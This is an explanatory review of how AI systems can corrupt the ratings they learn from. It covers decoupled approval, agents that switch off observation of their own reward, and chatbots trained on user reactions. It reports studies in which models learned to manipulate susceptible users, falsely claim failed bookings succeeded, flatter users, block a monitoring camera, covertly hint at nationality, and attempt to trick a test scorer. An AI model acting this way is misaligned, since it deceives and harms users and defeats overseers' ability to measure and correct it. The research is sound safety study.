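Suppose an assistant can give a careful reply that satisfies 70% of users or a quick one that satisfies 60%. It also shows a cheerful animation after every quick reply, which raises reported satisfaction by 15 points. In an ordinary survey about the reply just sent, careful replies would score 70% and quick ones 75%, so training would favour quick replies.

If the assistant instead asked about an independently chosen kind of reply, the animation would raise the ratings of both kinds. With half of its replies quick, careful replies would average 77.5% and quick ones 67.5%, keeping the 10-point gap, consistent with the proof. Decoupling therefore protects against a general lift in mood, whatever causes it.

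Separating the action from the question doesn't protect against a system that also chooses which past episode the user rates. Suppose users are satisfied with 70% of careful replies and 60% of quick ones. When the question is about careful replies, the assistant picks one at random, but when it is about quick replies, the assistant picks one that the user thanked it for. If users are satisfied with 90% of those, quick replies will score higher than careful ones, 90% to 70%, because the selection adds 30 points to the score for quick replies and none to the score for careful ones.

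To see where the proof breaks down, let c(k) be the average distortion of a question about k. The corruption adds

Σ c(k) ∇π(k | s)

to the average update. If c(k) is the same for every k, it comes outside the sum and the rest is zero, as before. Otherwise, training moves the policy towards the replies with the highest δ(s, k) + c(k), even though the assistant chose the subject of the question independently of its latest action.

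Quick replies can still score higher when the assistant treats both kinds of reply the same way. Suppose it always picks an episode that ended in thanks, and that 92% of thankful users are satisfied after careful replies and 94% after quick ones. Quick replies score higher because this rule raises their score by 34 points and the careful replies' score by only 22.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise ratings only for questions about the same action. For example, if pressing the button adds 10 to ratings for questions about the button and nothing to ratings for questions about work, and the agent presses it with probability b, then work receives an average rating of 1 and the button receives 10b. Decoupled learning favours work when b is below 10%, which makes the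 agent press the button even less often, but favours the button when b is above 10%. The researchers suspect that decoupling can help in such cases when harmful actions are rare, but they leave the proof to future work.

Rating scales cause a milder problem. If a good mood adds one star on a five-star scale, a 4 becomes a 5 but a 5 stays the same, which can hide the difference between two replies. That alone wouldn't put the worse reply ahead. Nonresponse is more serious because the proof assumes that every question gets an answer, so it doesn't cover users who ignore the survey or agents that can prevent themselves from seeing a reward.

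A satisfaction survey also can't easily provide decoupled approval, because the user may have to rate a reply that the assistant never sent. People can say whether a proposed reply looks sensible, but not how satisfied they were with a reply they didn't receive. Uesato and colleagues note that approval may be harder to give when it requires imagining the consequences of an action that wasn't taken.

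Surveying real sessions at random avoids this difficulty and stops the assistant from picking its best episodes. But the question is then about the reply the user has just received, so the animation again raises that reply's rating. A company could compromise by asking about a random session from the previous week, so that today's animation would often raise the rating of a different reply. But if some users got quick replies and animations all week, their good mood would again raise the ratings of quick replies in particular.

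### Later experiments

More recent experiments test related ideas, but not decoupled approval of user surveys. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models that graded their own work. When the grade was also the reward, one model's reward on a summarising task rose to about 0.95 out of 1, but its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside measure.

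In another condition, the models still graded themselves, but the grades didn't affect the reward. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward. Removing the incentive reduced the inflation, but the grades were still inaccurate. Africa and Ting also call this decoupling, but they separated the grade from the reward, whereas Uesato and colleagues separated the action from the question.

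*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a method closer to Uesato and colleagues' approval agents. The agent optimises one step at a time, and an overseer gives approval based on how useful each step seems for the future. This is meant to prevent plans in which an early step secretly makes a later reward easier to get.

One of DeepMind's experiments resembles selective asking. An agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects that the box has gone in. By first pushing a box in front of the camera, the agent can put both boxes into the hole and collect two rewards. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but agents trained one step at a time with approval didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces this experiment and adds versions in which the approval is learned.

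In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications as summaries without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that using nationality earned more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. The one-step method didn't, as long as the approval used in training was based only on the summary.

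The hints came back when approval depended on results. In that version, a frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Farquhar and colleagues describe this set-up as conceptually related to decoupled approval, and conclude that an overseer should judge a plan by whether it seems good, not by how it turned out.

Satisfaction surveys don't meet that condition, because people answer them after seeing how things turned out. A company could meet it by asking reviewers to judge replies before users see them, but it would then measure the reviewers' expectations rather than the users' satisfaction. The method also doesn't solve single-step problems. If flattery immediately improves a reply's rating, training one step at a time will still reward it.

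## Agents that can switch off the observation of their own reward

Decoupled approval offers no guarantee if the agent can avoid receiving a bad rating. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models agents with that ability. Its formal model is probably the closest one in reinforcement learning to a product that controls its own satisfaction survey.

### The environment and the monitor

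A monitored Markov decision process has two parts. The *environment* contains the task and produces a reward after every action, as in the standard model. The *monitor* determines whether the agent sees that reward, and has its own state and its own reward. At each step the agent takes a *joint action* (a^E, a^M), in which a^E affects the environment and a^M is directed at the monitor. It then observes

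r̂ = M(r^E, s^M, a^M),

where r^E is the environment's reward, s^M is the monitor's state and M is the monitor function. The result is either a number or ⊥, a symbol that means "unobserved".

The agent's goal is to maximise

Σ γ^(t−1) (r^E_t + r^M_t),

where r^M is the monitor's reward, often a cost, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The sum includes the true r^E even at steps where the agent sees only ⊥, so the agent can't do better simply by looking away.

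In a survey, a^E might be an assistant's reply, a^M the choice to show the survey, and r^M the annoyance it causes. The monitor's state can include a cool-off period, because showing a survey today guarantees that the reward will be unobserved (⊥) for the next few weeks.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who provides the rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer sees any reward, but the task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

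Parisi and colleagues describe a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. A designer could treat this as a delayed penalty that arrives when the owner finds the wet floor, but the robot could avoid that penalty if the floor dries first or if it learns to spill water only where the owner won't notice. In the monitored model, a spill carries the same penalty whether or not anyone sees it.

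*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a monitoring button. The agent starts beside a small coin at the left end, and a larger coin lies at the far right. The agent receives the reward for any coin it collects but sees that reward only if it has pressed the button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but an agent that has never pressed it cannot know this.

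### Three ways to treat a missing rating

When an agent receives ⊥, its learning algorithm has to handle the missing value, and some ways of doing so create an incentive to withhold surveys. The earlier example of 60% good sessions and 40% bad ones shows this. If a satisfied user counts as +1 and a dissatisfied user as −1, good sessions average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and bad ones 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the true average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = 0.32. The table assumes that everyone who sees a survey answers it.

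| Treatment of sessions without a survey | Survey after every session | Survey only after good sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Leave them out of the average | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Fill them in from an unbiased estimate | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If the agent withholds surveys in bad sessions, counting the missing ratings as zero removes the 0.16 that those sessions would have subtracted from the score. Excluding the missing ratings also shrinks the denominator, so the score becomes the average for good sessions alone. With an unbiased estimate, a bad session contributes −0.4 whether or not the user sees a survey, so the agent gains nothing by withholding the survey.

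The effect of counting missing ratings as zero depends on the rating scale. If dissatisfied users counted as 0 instead of −1, surveying everyone would yield a reward of 0.66 and surveying only after good sessions would yield 0.54, so withholding surveys would lower the reward. On the scale from −1 to +1, counting missing ratings as zero places every unsurveyed user halfway between satisfied and dissatisfied, which overrates bad sessions.

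A designer might therefore fill in a very low value, such as −1. This works if the agent can survey everyone, but not if a cap limits it to a fixed share q of sessions. If v is the value for a missing rating, the average reward is

q × (average rating among surveyed sessions) + (1 − q) × v.

The second term is now constant, so the agent can raise its reward only by surveying sessions with better ratings, and this incentive remains whatever constant value v takes. With q at 10% and v at −1, for example, surveying random sessions yields a reward of −0.87, and surveying only good ones yields −0.82.

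In a monitored decision process, the goal always includes the unseen rewards, so selective asking is a failure of the learning algorithm. If a company mistakenly made the average observed rating the goal, selective asking would be the best policy, and a better algorithm would find it sooner. None of the experiments with monitored decision processes described here trains an agent on that goal, so the 0.80 in the table comes from a calculation rather than an experiment.

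### Five algorithms on a small grid

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three locations, A, B and C. Travel between A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and +2 in the other, while travel between B and C gives −1 and +1. An agent that counts an unobserved reward (⊥) as zero can ask for monitoring only on the +2 leg between A and B. The round trip then appears to give a total reward of +2, although the true total is −8.

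They then tested five versions of Q-learning on a grid of nine squares, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In the first task, it can ask to see its reward at any step, for a penalty of 0.2. The second task adds squares with a penalty of 10. The third replaces the request with a button on the grid that turns monitoring on and off, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step that monitoring is on. In all three tasks, the best policy is to take a safe route to the goal and avoid monitoring where possible.

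| Treatment of ⊥ | Request only | Penalty squares | Penalty squares and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Skip the update | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Separate estimates of task rewards and monitoring costs, combined to choose both actions | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Separate estimates, with the task action chosen first | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Fill in from a learned reward model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

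Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 runs. The agent that counted ⊥ as zero crossed the penalty squares without monitoring and observed its reward only when that reward was positive. A system that shows its survey only after good sessions behaves the same way.

Skipping the update produced an agent that always asked for monitoring. This differs from leaving missing ratings out of an average, because the algorithm never revises its estimate for an action whose reward it doesn't observe. In the survey example, the estimated value of asking would settle at 0.8 after good sessions and −0.4 after bad ones, while the estimate for not asking would stay at its arbitrary starting value. That starting value would therefore determine who gets a survey. An agent that started at 0 would ask only after good sessions, one that started at −1 would always ask, and one that started at +1 would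 end up never asking.

The successful algorithm keeps a running average of the rewards observed for each combination of environment state and action, and uses that average whenever it receives ⊥. The average does not depend on the monitor's state, so a penalty square has the same estimated reward with or without monitoring. The algorithm took longer to learn than an agent that observed every reward, up to twice as long when the rewards were noisy.

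Once its estimates are accurate, this agent has no reason to keep monitoring its reward. If each survey lowered the reward by 0.2, surveying everyone would yield 0.12 per session and surveying nobody 0.32. Stopping is the right choice in a grid whose rewards never change, but a company whose users' expectations change would need to keep surveying to notice when its estimates became outdated.

### Why optimistic agents don't press the button

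An agent needs to observe rewards before it can estimate them, and common exploration methods may not lead it to do so. Many algorithms give untried actions high estimates, which fall if the observed rewards are lower. In the corridor, an agent that collects a coin without pressing the button sees ⊥, so its estimate doesn't fall. Both coins keep the same high estimate, so the agent keeps collecting the small one because it is closer, and pressing the button appears only to lower its total reward.

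Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling solve this by choosing where to explore from counts of past visits. The agent goes to try its least-tried combination of state and action whenever (log t)/N is above a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times it has tried that combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The counts don't depend on rewards, so missing rewards can't distort them.

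The experiments tested this on several grids with five monitors. One monitor hid half of the positive and negative rewards at random. The others required the agent to make a penalized request, press a button, find the one available expert among several, or complete a sequence of penalized actions. Only the count-based method found the best policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs for every grid and monitor. A survey system could apply the same idea by showing more surveys in the kinds of session it has rarely surveyed, whatever scores it expects.

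### Rewards that the agent can never learn

Parisi and colleagues prove that their reward-model algorithm eventually finds the best policy in problems with finitely many states and actions, under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every combined state of the environment and monitor from every other. Each task reward must be observable under some circumstances. The monitor must be truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

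The proof also needs a condition beyond the three listed. The monitor function takes the true reward as an input, so the chance of seeing a rating can depend on the rating itself. For example, if satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to answer, the running average after bad sessions will settle near −0.08 instead of −0.4. Every answer is truthful and every kind of session yields answers, so all three conditions can hold while the estimate stays wrong.

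The monitor that hid half of the positive and negative rewards never hid a reward of zero, so here too the chance of observing a reward depended on its value. That does no harm if an action always earns the same reward, because the agent can learn it from one observation. Survey answers, however, vary between people in the same situation, and none of these experiments tests what happens when dissatisfied people are less likely to answer.

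If the agent can never see some reward, it can't distinguish between problems that differ only in that reward. A problem is *solvable* if a single policy is optimal both for it and for every problem the agent can't tell apart from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise. Suppose an assistant can pass a difficult request to a human, which earns an average rating of 0.2, or handle it alone, after which the product never shows a survey. Handling it alone could be worth anything from −1 to +1. The assistant should handle it alone if the true value is above 0.2, but it can't learn that value from any number of surveys about other sessions unless something links them to this one.

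Kazemipour and colleagues use a *minimax* rule, under which the agent assumes that any reward it can never see has the lowest possible value and chooses the best policy on that assumption. In their illustration, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent never sees the result of taking the third. The agent therefore takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the treasure. Under the same rule, the assistant would pass difficult requests to a human.

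This rule also discourages withholding surveys. If an agent never surveyed users after bad sessions, each of those sessions would count as −1 and its average would be 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08, well below the 0.32 from surveying everyone. But the algorithm drops the worst-case assumption for a combination of state and action after one observation, so the protection is weak if the agent can choose which session supplies that observation.

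During learning, an agent that assumes the worst about an action may never try to observe its result. The algorithm therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent seeks rewards it hasn't yet seen and episodes in which it follows the best policy it can find while assuming the worst about those rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how many steps the agent spends doing noticeably worse than the minimax policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If users answered 2% of surveys, the limit would be fifty times as high as if everyone answered. A separate proof for a simpler problem shows that this dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

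The main test is a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake that carries a penalty of 10. Some other squares carry the same penalty, but the agent never sees it. The new algorithm learned to avoid those squares and reach the treasure, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was switched on. Giving the algorithm an accurate description of this monitor reduced the number of steps it needed by an average of 30%.

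The count-based method from 2024 kept visiting the squares with unseen penalties because it started with random estimates of their rewards and never received any evidence to correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that low initial estimates would eventually have fixed this. Their algorithm did better in 43 of 48 further combinations of task and monitor, and about equally well in the other five. These experiments use simulated rewards and no human raters, so they don't test how people respond when a system repeatedly asks for feedback.

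### Generalising from sessions with ratings to those without

A table of averages treats every situation separately, so a rating for one can't be used to estimate another. A neural network can use similarities between situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated plant-watering robot on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

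In the first task, the robot could see its reward by accepting a penalty of 0.2. With a learned reward model, it soon stopped asking and watered the plants nearly as well as possible. The other two treatments failed again, but differently than in the small grid. The agent that counted ⊥ as zero always asked for monitoring, and the one that skipped updates asked only when watering. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the learning method and the task, so a designer can't predict it from the treatment of missing ratings alone.

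In the second task, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. For a table-based agent this would be unsolvable, because the plants on the right might need different care. The network assumed that they were the same and watered them almost equally well. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure this with the ratio

average squared error in predicted rewards where the agent sees no reward / average squared error where it does.

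A ratio near 1 means that the predictions work equally well in both places, and here it was 1.004.

They then added cacti to the right half, where watering one gave a reward of −1. The robot never observed this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The ratio rose to about 2 billion. It was that large mostly because the errors in the monitored left half were so small. Mistaking a reward of −1 for +1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the average error on the left must have been close to zero.

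To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. At each step of training the policy, they drew ten models and used either the average of the five that rated the policy worst or just the one that rated it worst. They treated disagreement between the models as a sign that the robot was in an unfamiliar situation.

In this task the robot could see the results of watering both plants and cacti on the left, but the right half also contained five unfamiliar types of plant. The robot with an ordinary reward model watered one of these about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. Both cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than before. But caution doesn't reveal what the unfamiliar plants need, so the cautious robot would let them dry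 out if they needed water.

### Paying to see the reward

*Active reinforcement learning* is an earlier and simpler model in which the agent can always see its reward by paying a fixed price. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, define each choice as a pair (i, a), where a is the action and i is 1 if the agent pays to see the reward and 0 if it doesn't. Its total reward for the step is

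r − c × i,

where r is the reward for the action and c is the query cost. As in a monitored decision process, rewards count whether or not the agent sees them.

If c is very high, the agent should never ask and should rely on what it already knows. If c is very low, it can ask every time. In between, it has to judge whether the information will improve enough later decisions. Suppose an assistant has a familiar reply worth 0.32 and a new one that is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or −0.4. If it tries the new reply once and pays to see the result, it expects to lose 0.12 on that try, plus the query cost. In return, it has a 50% chance of gaining 0.48 on each later reply. With n replies left, including the trial, the expected gain is

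0.24(n − 1) − 0.12 − c.

When the agent has ten replies left, asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 2.04. Asking is never worthwhile on the last reply, because the agent has no later decision to improve.

Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the agent aims to earn rewards and learns about them only as far as this helps. If the rewards are survey answers that a company also uses to measure satisfaction, the company wants an accurate score even when no decision by the agent depends on it. Krueger and colleagues also suggest that the query cost could vary with the situation. For a survey, it could be higher when the user is busy.

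Unlike active reinforcement learning, monitored decision processes allow for requests that fail, as when a user ignores a survey, and for actions that affect whether the agent can see rewards later, as when showing a survey starts a cool-off period.

Penalizing the agent for each survey doesn't by itself prevent selective asking. If missing ratings count as zero and each survey reduces the reward by 0.2, surveying after every session yields an average reward of 0.12 per session, while surveying only after good sessions yields 0.36. The penalty increases the selective rule's lead from 0.16 to 0.24, because the agent avoids the penalty when it skips surveys after bad sessions.

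## Language models trained on users' reactions

Chatbot companies have usually trained their language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Paid annotators compare replies, a *reward model* learns to predict which replies they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Some companies now also train on reactions from users, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. These reactions cost nothing to collect and come from the people the product should serve. The models don't control when a rating request appears, but they can influence whether and how users react.

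### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a chatbot is trained on ratings that it can raise by harmful means. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies.

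The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. KTO doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits the single ratings that chatbot companies usually get. After each round of training, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again. They did this in four kinds of conversation.

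| Conversation | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | Encourage it and leave out the risks |
| The user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
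| The user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model gave almost none except in some of the advice conversations. This surprised the researchers, because under KTO, better-rated replies turn up only through random variation in what the model already writes. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the starting model, also became more harmful after the same training.

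The timing of a rating matters in the booking conversations because a traveller who rates the chatbot straight away doesn't yet know that there is no ticket. The researchers fixed the timing, but a chatbot that controlled its own survey would have an incentive to ask before the trip.

### Targeting a few susceptible users

Not all users would probably reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first kind of conversation with a mix of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that they could give good ratings to harmful replies. The background information described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

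Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour when talking to them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information didn't say that the gameable users were gullible.

To see why training favours this, suppose that 2% of users are gameable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, while giving each user the kind of reply they approve of gets 100%. The extra 2 points come entirely from harming gameable users, but a manager would see a small improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two with gameable users, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

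Standard tests may miss the problem too. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, the chatbot scored no worse than the starting model on tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Those tests probably don't contain the cues that trigger its harmful replies.

The researchers also let a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces a reply.

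### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, which could give a company false confidence.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

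In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" As with DeepMind's tampering detector, training produced a behaviour that the safeguard didn't detect.

The filter was better at detecting extreme political agreement and encouragement of drug use, but it didn't always prevent these behaviors. Training on borderline conversations that the filter had let through could still produce a consistently harmful chatbot.

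### What simulated ratings can show

Experiments with simulated users can show that ordinary training teaches a model to find and exploit a weakness in how users rate it, but not how common that weakness is among real people, because the researchers built it into the simulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice conversations are unrealistic, since the user reliably enjoys the harmful activity. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of people rate chatbots this way, which seems plausible.

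The simulated users also rate every conversation. If real users rated one message in a thousand, a million messages would yield 1,000 ratings, only about 20 of them from a susceptible 2% of users. That might be too few for a model to learn whom to target, although a popular chatbot could collect thousands of times as many. Susceptible users might also be more willing to give ratings. If they rated messages five times as often as other users, they would supply 9% of the ratings.

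Williams and colleagues didn't test on real users because repeatedly deploying the models would be expensive and could harm people. They instead cite Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers. Users may be easier to exploit than annotators, because a chatbot can learn about the user during the conversation but usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it.

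### Love reactions at Meta

Evidence from real users shows milder behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, which users give by pressing and holding a message and choosing a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart, to estimate the probability that a reply would receive one. They then trained a larger Llama model on a combination of this estimate and separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts varied between versions.

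Meta randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million messages.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts per message | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is too large to be chance. The evidence for the 9.7% rise is weaker (p = 0.034), especially since the test treated every message as independent when many must have come from the same people.

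The chatbot learned to say goodbye because users often give a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is the closest example here to a model learning to steer users towards the moment when they give ratings.

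The training target helps explain this. Meta labeled a reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't, so a correct answer that satisfied someone but prompted no reaction got the same label as a useless one. Like TikTok's formula for videos, the reward model's prediction combines how much users like a reply with how willing they are to respond. A chatbot can raise that prediction by pleasing people more or by creating moments when they are more likely to react.

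The farewells can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in the heart rate. They rose by about 2 per 100 messages, so if each was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, they would have raised the rate by about 2%. The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Ending conversations early could raise the rate in another way, because Meta counted hearts per message. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain ten messages each, and ten of the conversations end with a heart. The rate is 0.1%. If the conversations shrank to 7.8 messages on average and still produced ten hearts, the rate would rise by 28%. Counting hearts per user would show how much of the increase came from shorter conversations.

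Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return, so prompting more hearts won't necessarily make people stay.

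Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts per message. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high, but leave this to future work.

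A designer could instead treat silence as missing information. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from users' reactions. The paper's instructions for labelling those reactions don't count silence, sarcasm or thanks only for the effort as clear verdicts. This avoids treating every quiet user as dissatisfied, but a system then isn't penalized for a failure that leaves the user silent.

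### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began restoring the previous version because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

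The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so probably amplified the problem.

OpenAI presents this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and the company doesn't report a test that removed only the thumbs data. The incident therefore supports the view that training on user ratings can encourage flattery, but doesn't show how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

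OpenAI's checks before release failed partly because they relied on evidence similar to that used in training. The company compared the new version with the old one in a small A/B test, using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results looked good. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, those ratings will favour a flattering model in the test as well as in training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

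The update may have satisfied people, at least at first. If so, the ratings were accurate, but immediate satisfaction was a poor goal. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, partly supports this view. It says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A later survey could measure that better, though it would miss people who had stopped using ChatGPT.

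### Models that shape their own preference data

In RLHF, the language model usually writes the replies that annotators compare, so it can influence what they appear to prefer. *Alignment Tampering* shows this with a model whose better replies also contain an unwanted feature.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to give two types of reply to messages containing "can you". About half were good replies that mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor replies that didn't. They then collected four replies to each of 5,120 messages, had GPT-4.1 rank them in place of human annotators, and paired the best reply to each message with the worst.

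Only the preferred reply mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.12%. A survey of human judges gave similar results, with 36% and 1.3%. When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

Training on these preferences raised the share of replies that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. The model also gave better answers, so a measure of quality alone would show only an improvement. The researchers found similar effects with nine other biases, including promoting Coca-Cola, making sexist claims and speaking in favour of the model's own survival. They tested these nine biases with *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N replies and the reward model picks one.

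A simple calculation shows why picking the best reply strengthens the bias. If a share b of replies contain the unwanted feature, and those replies are always better, then

P(chosen reply has the feature) = 1 − (1 − b)^N.

In a version of the experiment without the "can you" trigger, 45% of single replies mentioned AI. The formula predicts 70% with two replies to choose from and 91% with four. The actual figures were lower, at 65% and 82%, because the replies that mentioned AI weren't always better. With sixteen replies, the share reached 97%.

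The effect depends on how quality is related to the unwanted feature. When replies with the feature were only slightly better than those without it, choosing from sixteen replies raised their share from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of reply were about equally good, the share didn't rise.

Using an independent reward model didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried four such models that slightly disfavoured the word "AI" in otherwise similar replies, but all four still selected more replies containing it because those replies were better.

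Collecting new preferences after each round of training eventually limited the bias toward mentioning AI, but the fifth round also produced smaller gains in quality. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features kept the share of replies mentioning AI to at most 59% and 67%. Replies from models trained with these reward models beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for a third reward model, under which the share reached 100%.

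Thumbs ratings have the same weakness as these comparisons, because they show that someone liked a reply but not why. The researchers deliberately linked quality to bias in the experiment, and *Alignment Tampering* does not settle whether such a link arises in ordinary training. Meta's result makes the broader concern more plausible, because nobody set out to train the chatbot to associate farewells with hearts. Users' habits created that link, and training strengthened it.

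### User tampering in recommenders

Researchers raised a similar concern about recommender systems before chatbots became widely used. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; preprint 2021) defines "user tampering" as changing people's opinions through recommendations in order to increase later engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system to recommend 30 political articles to each of five kinds of simulated user, who became more partisan after seeing articles from the opposing side. With left-wing users, the system first tested their preferences, then showed them mainly right-wing articles, and finally recommended the left-wing articles they had become more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. A simple policy that didn't manipulate users this way earned about as many clicks, but repeated training runs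 still produced the manipulative policy. The simulation assumed that opposing articles polarise people, so it can't show how strongly a real recommender would affect opinions. Williams and colleagues later found similar behaviour in a chatbot whose advice influenced what simulated users did and therefore how they rated it, but their study doesn't show that this happens with real people.

### The missing experiment on survey timing

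The trained models above didn't need to investigate how people rated them. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from the research nonprofit METR, examines a case in which OpenAI agents tried to learn how to trick the automated system scoring their cybersecurity test. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face became part of that effort.

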